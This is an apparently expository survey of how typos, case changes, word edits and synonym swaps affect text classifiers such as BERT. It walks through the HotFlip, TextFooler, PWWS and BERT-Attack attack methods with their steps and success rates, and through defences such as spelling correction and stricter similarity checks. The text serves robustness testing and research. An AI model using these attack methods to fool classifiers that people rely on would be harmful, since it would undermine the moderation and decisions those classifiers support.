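Random edits can turn one word into another. Changing one letter turns "not" into "now", for example, which may reverse the correct label. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) therefore left "not", "no", "never" and "without" untouched when adding typos. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) used a broader rule and accepted a changed letter only if the result was not already a word in the vocabulary.

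### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

WordPiece, the tokeniser that BERT uses, works through a word from left to right and always takes the longest piece in its vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary contains "bleeding", "bleed" and "b", along with the pieces "-ke", "-ed", "-ig", "-ing" and "-n", where the hyphen marks a piece that continues a word. A typist hits "k" instead of "l":

1. For the correct spelling, the tokeniser finds "bleeding" in its vocabulary and produces one token.
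2. For "bkeeding" it finds no entry, so it tries shorter and shorter beginnings until only "b" is left.
3. It treats the remainder, "keeding", in the same way and produces "-ke", "-ed" and "-ing".
4. The model looks up a vector for each token. Training has shaped the vector for "bleeding" on sentences about wounds, drugs and surgery. The pieces "b" and "-ke" occur in all sorts of unrelated words, so their vectors carry almost no information about blood.
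5. The later layers combine the vectors of all the tokens in the text. They may recover the word from its fragments and the rest of the sentence, or they may not.

Two typos of the same size can do very different amounts of damage, depending on where they fall in the word. With the same vocabulary, "bleedign" becomes "bleed", "-ig" and "-n", which keeps the informative part of the word.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tokenisation separately from spelling by giving language models correctly spelt school mathematics problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B solved 93.0% of the problems, compared with 95.6% under normal tokenisation. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8% to 69.6%, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models can evidently reassemble words from single letters.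 This gives little reassurance about a fine-tuned BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as Qwen3-0.6B. The task was also mathematics, where a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Tokens that mix inserted letters with the original text can do more harm than tokens that are merely small. Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character of the problems, and Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two letters per character. The tokeniser had often merged an inserted "A" with its neighbours into a single token. When the researchers forced one token per character, the anomaly disappeared.

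Typos can disturb a model's processing even when they don't change how words are split into tokens. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. Their model used one token per character, so a substituted letter could not change how a word was split. They then examined the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this state down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nearly 30% more features became active when every word contained a typo than when the text was clean.

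### Capital letters

A cased model's tokeniser treats "Warfarin", "warfarin" and "WARFARIN" as three different strings. The all-capitals version is the most likely to be split into fragments because it rarely appears in ordinary text. An uncased model's tokeniser converts all three to lowercase first, so case tests are pointless for that model.

The uncased model, however, can distinguish "US" from "us" or "AIDS" from "aids" only by context. A cased model can use capitals as evidence of meaning, but it can also rely on them as a surface cue. If most of the spam in a training set is in capitals, the classifier may learn to reject capitals instead of spam. Converting a legitimate message to capitals exposes this problem, since the correct label stays the same.

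### Words, subwords, characters and bytes

The effect of a typo depends on the units the model splits text into. A word-level classifier has a fixed word list, and it either ignores any string not on the list or replaces it with a general "unknown" token. A misspelling therefore deletes the word from the input. This is a serious loss if the label depends on that word, but all misspellings have the same effect, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. A subword model such as BERT keeps some of the word in fragments, as in the "bkeeding" example.

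A character-level model reads one letter at a time, so "bkeeding" differs from "bleeding" in only one of eight positions. One might expect such a model to cope well with typos. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed how badly a character-level news classifier could fail when an attacker picked the letters. Their method, HotFlip, uses the fact that the network receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with an entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b at position j moves the 1 from one entry to another. HotFlip estimates what this does to the loss J, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability:

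estimated change in J = ∂J/∂xⱼ(b) − ∂J/∂xⱼ(a)

Each derivative measures how fast the loss would rise if that entry grew slightly. Suppose the derivatives at the last letter of "mood" are 0.2 for "d", 0.5 for "x" and 1.4 for "P". Changing "d" to "P" should then raise the loss by about 1.2, and changing it to "x" by about 0.3. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivatives for every character at every position. Trying the changes one by one would be much slower, because a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible replacements.

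In one HotFlip example, the classifier labeled a report about the Soweto township's 100th birthday "World" with 57% confidence. After "mood" was changed to "mooP", it chose "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. For attacks with several changes, HotFlip runs a beam search and recalculates the derivatives after each edit. The researchers allowed it to change up to 10% of the characters in a text. It succeeded on more than 90% of the texts, even when they counted only wrong answers with at least 90% confidence. When they lowered that threshold to 50%, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character text. The changes barely affected crowd workers' median accuracy, which was 87.5% on clean texts and 85.7% on attacked ones.

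Ebrahimi and colleagues then looked at how the classifier represented the altered words. After one edit, the vector for "loral" (from "local") was closest to that of "moral", and the vector for "taln" (from "talk") was closest to that of "tall". They argue that a character-level model is fragile because it computes a specific vector for any string, and this vector can be close to that of the wrong word. They chose these examples because the original word was no longer among the five nearest words, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is.

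Training on noisy text helped much more when the noise resembled the attack. After ordinary training, the attack, now limited to replacing letters, succeeded on 98.2% of the texts. Adding randomly misspelt examples to the training data lowered this to 95.6%, and examples with letters chosen by gradient lowered it to 69.3%. The gradient-based training also reduced the error rate on clean text from 8.27% to 7.65%. The attack still succeeded often, partly because the training used a faster, weaker version of it that made all its changes at once.

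Byte-level models read text as bytes, the numerical codes that computers use to store it. A byte has only 256 possible values, so no string is ever unknown. Each English letter is one byte, and "warfarni" has the same eight bytes as "warfarin" with the last two swapped. A Cyrillic "а" takes two bytes where the Latin letter takes one, so the model can tell the look-alikes apart. RoBERTa's tokeniser also starts from bytes, but it merges frequent sequences into subwords before the network receives them, so RoBERTa is not a byte-level model. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2022) reported that its byte-level language model was considerably more robust to noise than a comparable subword model. Byte sequences are longer, however, and need more computation. The *ByT5* finding does not conflict with HotFlip, because it concerns average behaviour under random noise, while HotFlip searches for the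 worst case.

### Random typos in recent models

Delaunay audited five decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. These models read a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer, without generating any text. The typos were letter swaps and substitutions in content words of at least three letters. A separate test lowercased the whole text and removed the punctuation.

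The tests used three datasets. e-SNLI contains ordinary natural language inference pairs. HANS contains pairs designed to catch classifiers that answer "follows" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. For example, "The nurse beside the pilot laughed" contains the words "the pilot laughed" but does not mean that the pilot laughed. The third dataset consists of artificial emergency notes, which the model sorts into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. The table shows the share of answers that changed in the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, and, in brackets, the change in accuracy in percentage points.

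| Perturbation | e-SNLI | HANS | Emergency notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 5% of content words | 2% (−2.0) | 0% (0.0) | 2% (−1.3) |
| Typos in 10% | 9% (−6.7) | 12% (−2.7) | 4% (−0.7) |
| Typos in 20% | 17% (−10.0) | 27% (−13.3) | 3% (−1.3) |
| Small letters, no punctuation | 1% (−0.7) | 2% (−0.7) | 9% (+2.7) |

The zeros for HANS at 5% probably reflect the length of its sentences rather than robustness. The sentences are so short that 5% of their content words often comes to less than one word, in which case the test changes nothing. At 20%, the model gave a different answer for more than a quarter of the pairs, probably because a random typo usually hits a word in only one of the two sentences, so a model that compares words by their exact form no longer finds a match. Larger models were steadier. With typos in 20% of the content words on e-SNLI, Tev1-4B and Clef-Flash-9B changed 8.3%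 of their answers and Nimble-9B changed 5.0%.

Tev1-0.8B's apparent best result was on the emergency notes, where only 3% of its answers changed at the highest typo rate. However, it labelled only 63.7% of the clean notes correctly, mostly because it put urgent patients in the immediate class. Typos are less likely to change a classifier's answers when it heavily favours one class.

Lowercasing the text and removing its punctuation mattered most on these notes. Delaunay made both changes together, so the 9% cannot be attributed to either one alone. Removing punctuation is also riskier in clinical text than elsewhere, because losing the slash would corrupt a blood pressure reading such as 68/40.

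A classifier can handle typos well and still misuse the words it reads. Delaunay measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. For Tev1-0.8B, the error was 0.037 on clean e-SNLI, and the heaviest typos added only 0.030. On clean HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap, it was 0.213. The model's reliance on word overlap was a much larger problem than its sensitivity to spelling, and a typo test alone can miss it.

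Suresh and colleagues found larger losses from fewer typos. They misspelt words in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and left the instructions and worked examples clean. They averaged the results over five random sets of typos.

| Model | Accuracy on clean questions | With typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
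| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano writes out its reasoning before it answers, and most of that reasoning showed signs that it had detected the typo. Its score still fell by almost five points, so detecting an error did not guarantee a correct answer.

Typos in 5% of the words lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 7.3 points, and raising the rate to 75% lowered it by only 6.1 more. The size of the first drop is surprising. It may be partly because exam questions can depend on one technical term, but one would then expect many more terms to fail at the higher rate. The comparison with the decision models is also loose, because the tasks and the rules for choosing words differ. A replication would help settle the matter if it reported accuracy separately for questions with and without a typo in a key term.

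In sentiment classification, how much noise lowers accuracy seems to depend more on the length of the text than on the number of labels. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, tested GPT-5-mini on four datasets with a mixture of swaps, keyboard errors, insertions, deletions and dropped words. On a straight-line fit, accuracy fell by 0.42 per unit of noise severity on SST2, 0.41 on Yelp, 0.37 on a set of financial news sentences and 0.21 on IMDB. IMDB may have fallen least because its reviews are much longer than SST2 sentences and have more words to make up for the damaged ones. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest a different reason, which is that IMDB has only two labels, so random guessing already gives 50%, whereas Yelp has five. This cannot be the full explanation, because SST2 also has two labels and fell the most. Since the noise included dropped words, the falls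 can't be attributed to spelling alone.

Khomiakov and Frellsen designed their test to catch models that perform equally well on heavily damaged input, which they reason may not be using the input properly. In a parallel experiment, they added noise to the numbers in 138 tables of data, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of them. Its median accuracy on clean data was 61.8% for the tables where noise had no clear effect and 69.1% for the others. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the one for the emergency notes.

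### Errors that affect whole words

Writers also leave out words, put them in the wrong order or add unnecessary detail. These errors are borderline cases of structural noise, because they leave the spelling intact but may change the meaning. In *ReqSeek*, Habib, Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort sentences from software specifications into requirements, system descriptions and background. They then edited the 480 test sentences in six ways. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the sentences given a label should have it) with recall (how many of the sentences that should have a label get it).

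| Edit | Severity according to the researchers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.95 |
| Added details | Minor | 0.94 |
| Reordered words | Minor | 0.92 |
| Removed details | Minor | 0.93 |
| All three minor edits together | Major | 0.90 |
| Removed signalling words | Major | 0.53 |
| All four edits together | Major | 0.50 |

The signalling words are verbs such as "shall" and "should", which the relevant international standard recommends for requirements. Habib and colleagues wanted a classifier that tolerates minor errors and rejects sentences that depart from the standard, and they interpret the results as confirming both. For the minor edits, they rely on the McNemar–Bowker test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two labels and showed no significant shift. Like McNemar's test, it misses changes that cancel each other out. F1 fell by only one to three points, which is better evidence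 of stability.

The results for the major edits are harder to interpret. Combining the three minor edits badly distorts a sentence's structure, but F1 was still 0.90 as long as "shall" remained. Removing the signalling words had by far the largest effect. The classifier therefore seems to respond much more to these words than to sentence structure, even though the training data included non-requirements with the same words to discourage this shortcut.

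Removing "shall" from a sentence can change its correct label. Under the researchers' labelling rules, "The system shall use TCP/IP for communication" is a requirement, while "Communication uses TCP/IP" describes the system. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be correct labels for the edited sentences.

### Spelling correction

One remedy for typos that change the tokens is to repair the text before the classifier receives it. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) does this with a separate network that predicts the intended word from its misspelt form and its context. The network encodes the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so swapping two inner letters does not change the input. When it does not recognise a word, it uses a fallback such as passing the word through unchanged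 or substituting a neutral word. An attack that altered a single, carefully chosen character lowered a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. With the word-recognition network in front, accuracy under attack was 75%, higher than with adversarial training or an ordinary spell checker.

A more accurate spelling corrector did not always make the classifier more robust. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the corrector by misspelling one word. A corrector that turns most misspellings into the same neutral word makes more mistakes, but it gives the attacker fewer outputs to choose from.

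Spelling correction can also damage text that was right. Prednisone and prednisolone are different steroids whose names differ by only two letters. A corrector whose dictionary has only one of them may replace the other, and unlike a typo, the wrong name looks normal to readers. Gene symbols, product codes and abbreviations are at similar risk because they are rare and resemble misspelt words.

Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, built a corrector for biomedical text that leaves a word alone when in doubt. It works in four steps:

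1. It skips most tokens of up to three characters, abbreviations in capitals, and strings that look like identifiers or consist mainly of digits.
2. For an unfamiliar word, it collects all reasonably common words within two character edits.
3. It scores each candidate by how often it occurs in the corpus and how often it appears next to the neighbouring words, and subtracts a penalty for each edit.
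4. It replaces the original only if the best candidate's score is higher by a set margin. For words already in the vocabulary the margin is larger.

The corrector changes "remdesivlr" to "remdesivir" but leaves "IL-6", the name of a signalling protein, unchanged. On 2,104 test cases, it repaired 94.61% of the errors and made no harmful edits to correct words. Hassan and colleagues had tuned its settings on separate data to avoid any harmful edits, so it could do worse on a corpus with different rare terms. With a smaller margin, it repaired more errors but occasionally rewrote abbreviations and identifiers.

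To test the effect on classification, the researchers used a word-level classifier to sort 10,000 abstracts of coronavirus papers into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. The classifier weighted each word by how distinctive it was and added up the evidence for each topic. The researchers compared four versions of the texts.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7732 |
| With simulated scanning errors | 0.7654 |
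| With scanning errors, then corrected | 0.7717 |
| Clean, then corrected | 0.7721 |

Hassan and colleagues emphasise that correction recovered about 80% of the loss, but the loss was less than one point, and the confidence interval for the gain (0.0001 to 0.0122) only just excludes zero. The simulation may also have understated the damage. It gave a word of length n an error probability of 0.15 ÷ √n, which is 7.5% for four letters and 5% for nine. A scanner that misreads letters at a constant rate would damage long words more often than short ones, and in biomedical text the long words include many of the drug and disease names that reveal the topic.

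The last row of the table is the most useful for deciding whether to install a corrector, because it shows the effect on clean text. Correction gained 0.63 points on noisy abstracts and lost 0.11 on clean ones. As a rough estimate, it would therefore improve overall results only if more than 15% of incoming texts were as noisy as the simulated ones. Hassan and colleagues recommend using it only for sources with scanning errors, and they advise keeping the raw text and recording every edit.

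The benefit of correcting text is less clear for subword models. The researchers also tested BioBERT, a BERT model further trained on biomedical papers, on 103 abstracts extracted from real documents, and correcting the text made no discernible difference. They attribute this to BioBERT's ability to recover words from fragments. That may be right, but one changed prediction among 103 abstracts moves accuracy by about a percentage point, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as the word-level classifier's.

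A large language model can also correct noisy text itself. In another experiment, Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every letter of the mathematics problems, and Qwen3-30B without its reasoning mode solved 43.4% of them. It solved 66.0% when the prompt told it to remove the noise first, and 78.8% when the prompt also included one worked example, compared with 94.1% on clean text. Some of its rewritten problems contained errors or left out critical information, and in those cases it usually gave the wrong answer. In text with drug names or codes, the model may change correct terms to wrong ones, as a careless spell checker can, and the tester can't check which words changed unless the rewritten version is stored.

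## Synonym swaps and whether they keep the meaning

A synonym swap replaces a word with another that should mean the same. The new word is spelt correctly, so damaged spelling can't explain a changed prediction, and the result shows more than a typo test would about how the classifier uses words. However, readers can still recognise "bleeding" in "bkeeding", while few English words are interchangeable in every sentence, so a synonym swap may change the correct label as well as the prediction.

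Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups reported that synonym attacks could fool good classifiers, including BERT, on most texts. Other researchers then examined the swapped words and concluded that many were not synonyms.

### Where the replacement words come from

WordNet is a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. An attack that looks up a word usually takes the synonyms of all its senses, including those that don't fit the sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" for the sense of "recommend" that means expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" for the sense that means pushing for something. An attack that ignores senses may well produce "I highly urge it", which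 is wrong in the review.

Word vectors supply many more candidates, because an attack can take a word's nearest neighbours. These often include antonyms, so *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced a way to adjust trained vectors so that antonyms move apart. The adjustment removes most opposites but leaves words that are related without being synonyms. In attacked news texts that Chiang and Lee reprint, "arthritis" became "bursitis", "Singapore" became "Malaysia", and a prize of 10 million dollars became one of 10 billion.

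A masked language model, such as BERT before fine-tuning, predicts a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Its predictions tend to suit the grammar and topic, but may not keep the original word's meaning. For example, both "great" and "dull" fit in "The film was [MASK]". An attack can also leave the original word visible and use the model's predictions for that position, which yields slightly more synonyms.

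Chiang and Lee took the words that an attack had replaced in news texts, used these methods to generate 30 candidate replacements for each word, and sorted the candidates by type with the help of WordNet. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in a wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Other words |
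|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Fewer than 1% of the candidates were synonyms in the right sense. The share of usable words is probably higher, because WordNet's synonym sets are small and nobody rated the words in the last column. Even so, an attack that uses these lists relies heavily on later checks to remove bad candidates.

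### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became the standard synonym attack. It is a greedy search that works through a text as follows:

1. Score each word's importance by deleting it. If the deletion alone changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score.
2. Sort the words by score and leave out stop words.
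3. For the highest-scoring word, take up to 50 nearest neighbours among the adjusted word vectors. Jin and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, although later studies give 0.5 as the setting.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Discard it if the new text is too far from the version before the swap, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a passage into a vector.
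6. Run the classifier on every version that is left. If any of them gets a wrong label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and return to step 3 with the next word.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. MR consists of single-sentence film reviews, and AG News contains news items sorted into four topics. The table shows the results for a fine-tuned BERT.

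| Dataset | Average words per text | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

Older networks did even worse. The accuracy of a convolutional network that read whole words fell from 89.2% to zero on IMDB after the attack changed 3.5% of the words. Ranking the words to choose which ones to change made the attack much stronger. When the researchers changed the same share of words at random positions instead, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% rather than 11.5%.

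Jin and colleagues asked people to judge the attacked texts, using 100 MR reviews and 100 pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions. Two judges gave the attacked text the same label as the original in 92% of cases for MR and 85% for SNLI. The average similarity between attacked and original texts was 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI, on a scale where 1 means similar, 0.5 ambiguous and 0 dissimilar.

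Their error analysis was less favourable. In one sentence the attack replaced "shows" with "testify", which matches a different sense of the verb. In another it replaced "biking" with "motorcycle", which broke the grammar. It also replaced "kid" with "girl", which would rarely affect the sentiment of a review but matters in inference. A premise about a kid in a red hat implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running.

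### What PWWS and BERT-Attack changed

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) presented the PWWS attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It takes candidate synonyms from WordNet and orders the swaps by combining how important each word is to the prediction with how far its best synonym lowers the correct label's probability. It has no similarity check. The version in TextAttack only prevents the attack from changing stop words or editing the same word twice.

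*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a masked language model to propose replacements, aiming for more fluent text. BAE, another 2020 attack, also takes candidates from BERT but sets a much stricter limit on sentence similarity.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran all four attacks against the same kind of fine-tuned BERT model, using 1,000 texts from AG News and 1,000 short Yelp reviews.

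| Attack | Source of candidates | Similarity required | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest adjusted vectors | Word 0.5, sentence 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | None | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT | Sentence 0.2 | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 50 predictions from BERT | Sentence 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |

BERT-Attack and BAE choose from similar sets of candidate replacements, so the gap between them is probably due mainly to the similarity limit, which excludes almost nothing when set at 0.2.

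### A good swap and a bad one

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes several attacked film reviews, two of which show what a tester has to check.

One reviewer wrote "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT correctly labelled this negative, but labelled it positive after the attack changed "film" to "films". The sentence is still grammatical and the reviewer is still telling people to stay away, so the correct label is still negative and the classifier is wrong. This swap is unusually safe because it changes only the form of the word and keeps its sense.

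Another review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT labelled it negative with 83.9% confidence. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT labelled the new version positive with 99.8% confidence. The two words overlap in meaning when "just" means "barely", but "always watchable yet just memorable" implies that the film is at least somewhat memorable, so the correct label is no longer clearly negative. TextFooler counted the text as a success, although BERT's new label may be reasonable for the changed review.

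Many swaps fall between these cases. TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction went from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. The adjectives are close in meaning and the praise is lukewarm either way, so most readers would probably give both versions the same label. When Morris and colleagues tightened the attack's similarity limits, it could no longer fool BERT on this review. Strict limits can therefore remove informative tests along with faulty ones.

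### What readers thought of the swaps

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reported that most attacks fooled their classifiers, but that the altered text was often unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label. Morris and colleagues then examined two attacks in more detail, TextFooler and the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and asked ten crowd workers whether the changes in each one preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set.

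These scores seem to conflict with the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues obtained because the two studies asked different questions. Jin and colleagues asked whether two texts were similar, while Morris and colleagues highlighted the differences and asked about meaning. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call texts similar when most of the words match, even if a changed word reverses the meaning.

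Hauser and colleagues had people rate individual swaps. For each attack, they took 100 swaps and showed each changed word with a few words of context. Five workers rated each swap on a seven-point scale. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5, meaning "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity but the smallest share of valid swaps, which suggests that high sentence similarity is a poor guarantee of a good replacement.

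Workers also rated word pairs without context, and PWWS did almost as well as TextFooler, averaging 3.83 out of 7 against 3.88. With context, PWWS fell to 2.70 and TextFooler only to 3.47. WordNet supplying real synonyms for the wrong sense of a word would explain this, and Chiang and Lee's analysis supports that explanation. In the 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on AG News that they examined, about 20% of the 26,600 swaps were synonyms in the right sense, 75% were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 4% were other forms of the same word. One attack changed "blood" to "lineage" in a report about a scientist who tested a poisoned politician's blood. The 20% is approximate because the software that identified each word's sense makes mistakes.

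Most attacks change several words, and a single bad swap can spoil the text. Hauser and colleagues therefore estimated how often every swap in an attack is valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

If 24% of TextFooler's word swaps are valid, then 24% of attacks that change one word are valid, 5.8% of those that change two, and 1.4% of those that change three. The researchers weighted these rates by how many words the attacks actually changed. They estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, less than 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. They therefore claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

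The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, but they are not. Hauser and colleagues argue that it probably overestimates validity, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even if each one is acceptable alone. The formula could also underestimate validity, because valid swaps may cluster in texts whose important words have good synonyms. Having readers judge whole attacked texts would test validity directly.

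### Stricter checks

Morris and colleagues used their ratings to set new limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, added the grammar checker LanguageTool, and called the result TFAdjusted. The table shows its effect on BERT and what happened when they removed one check at a time.

| Attack success | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
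| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| TFAdjusted without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

The word limit accounted for most of the effect. Crowd workers rated the texts that still fooled BERT at about 4 out of 5 for preserved meaning, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 before. Their accuracy at telling altered MR reviews from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where chance is 50%.

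The new constraints also allowed a fairer comparison of search methods. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler beat the older genetic attack, but the two attacks had different constraints. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR with TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With the stricter constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. However, its search needed far fewer queries, averaging 27 per text under the stricter constraints, against more than 4,000 for the genetic search.

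Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of a text with the version just before it, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original, at the same limits, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With limits of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

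Chiang and Lee doubt that higher limits can solve the problem. They tested how well a limit on word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It separated them almost perfectly from antonyms (0.98) and well from random common words (0.90), but poorly from synonyms in a wrong sense (0.63). The score for other forms of the same word was 0.43, so these forms tended to be closer to the original than real synonyms. Raising the limit therefore tends to remove real synonyms before it removes swaps like "film" to "films".

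Sentence encoders also did poorly at detecting changes in meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the similarity score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and swaps with antonyms scored about the same as swaps with synonyms. They attribute this to training, in which most encoders never learn to distinguish texts that share nearly all their words.

TFAdjusted's perfect grammar score is also doubtful. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which the grammar checker LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool detected only 0.97 errors per text. Chiang and Lee observed that TFAdjusted often chose ungrammatical verb forms, which easily pass the similarity limits and are often missed by the grammar checker.

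Hauser and colleagues found that both kinds of similarity score rose with human ratings. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the scores help to remove unrelated words, which make up most of the candidates, but can't reliably pick the right synonym from a group of close neighbours. Picking the synonym requires a person, or at least a method that takes the sense of the word into account.

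### How much one word can do

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports that 17% of TextFooler's successes against BERT on AG News and 49% on MR changed only one word. Hauser and colleagues estimated that 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, but they tested longer texts than those in MR. If 24% of single swaps were valid on MR too, one-word attacks alone would make about 12% of TextFooler's successes there valid.

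Xu and colleagues proposed two measures of this weakness. For each text that the classifier labels correctly, they replace one word at a time with a given word w and record whether the classifier mislabels any of the resulting versions.

κ(w) = texts that w can flip ÷ all correctly labelled texts

The measure κ (kappa) describes a single word's ability to change a classifier's predictions, and ρ (rho) describes the whole classifier's ability to resist such changes. ρ is the share of all text–word pairs in which the word cannot change the prediction for the text at any position, and it equals one minus the average κ over the vocabulary.

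Suppose a classifier has a five-word vocabulary and labels four texts correctly. One word can flip the labels of two texts, two words can flip one text each, and two words can flip none. A word's κ is the share of texts it can flip, so the κ values are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.2. Of the 4 × 5 = 20 text-word pairs, 4 allow a flip, so ρ, the share that don't, is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8.

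An exact calculation tries every word in every position, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for BERT on AG News and 115 hours for MR. Xu and colleagues also developed a faster estimate that masks each position, uses gradients to predict which words are most likely to change the label there, and runs the classifier on those words first. It stops after a set number of failures in a row. Because it can miss label changes, it gives a lower bound on κ and an upper bound on ρ.

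The exact results were:

| | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that 95% of words can each flip, at least | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Share of texts that the top 0.1% of words can flip, up to | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

Even with a ρ of 90.9%, an average of roughly 2,700 words per text can change the label when placed at some position, which is the remaining 9.1% of a vocabulary of about 30,000 words.

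Neither κ nor ρ accounts for whether a swap keeps the meaning. If a tester replaces "great" with "awful" in a positive review, a good classifier should change its answer, yet that change raises κ for "awful" and lowers ρ. As with invariance tests, a classifier that ignored its input would get a perfect score. The measures are useful for finding suspicious words and comparing versions of a classifier, but a high κ alone doesn't prove that the classifier is faulty.

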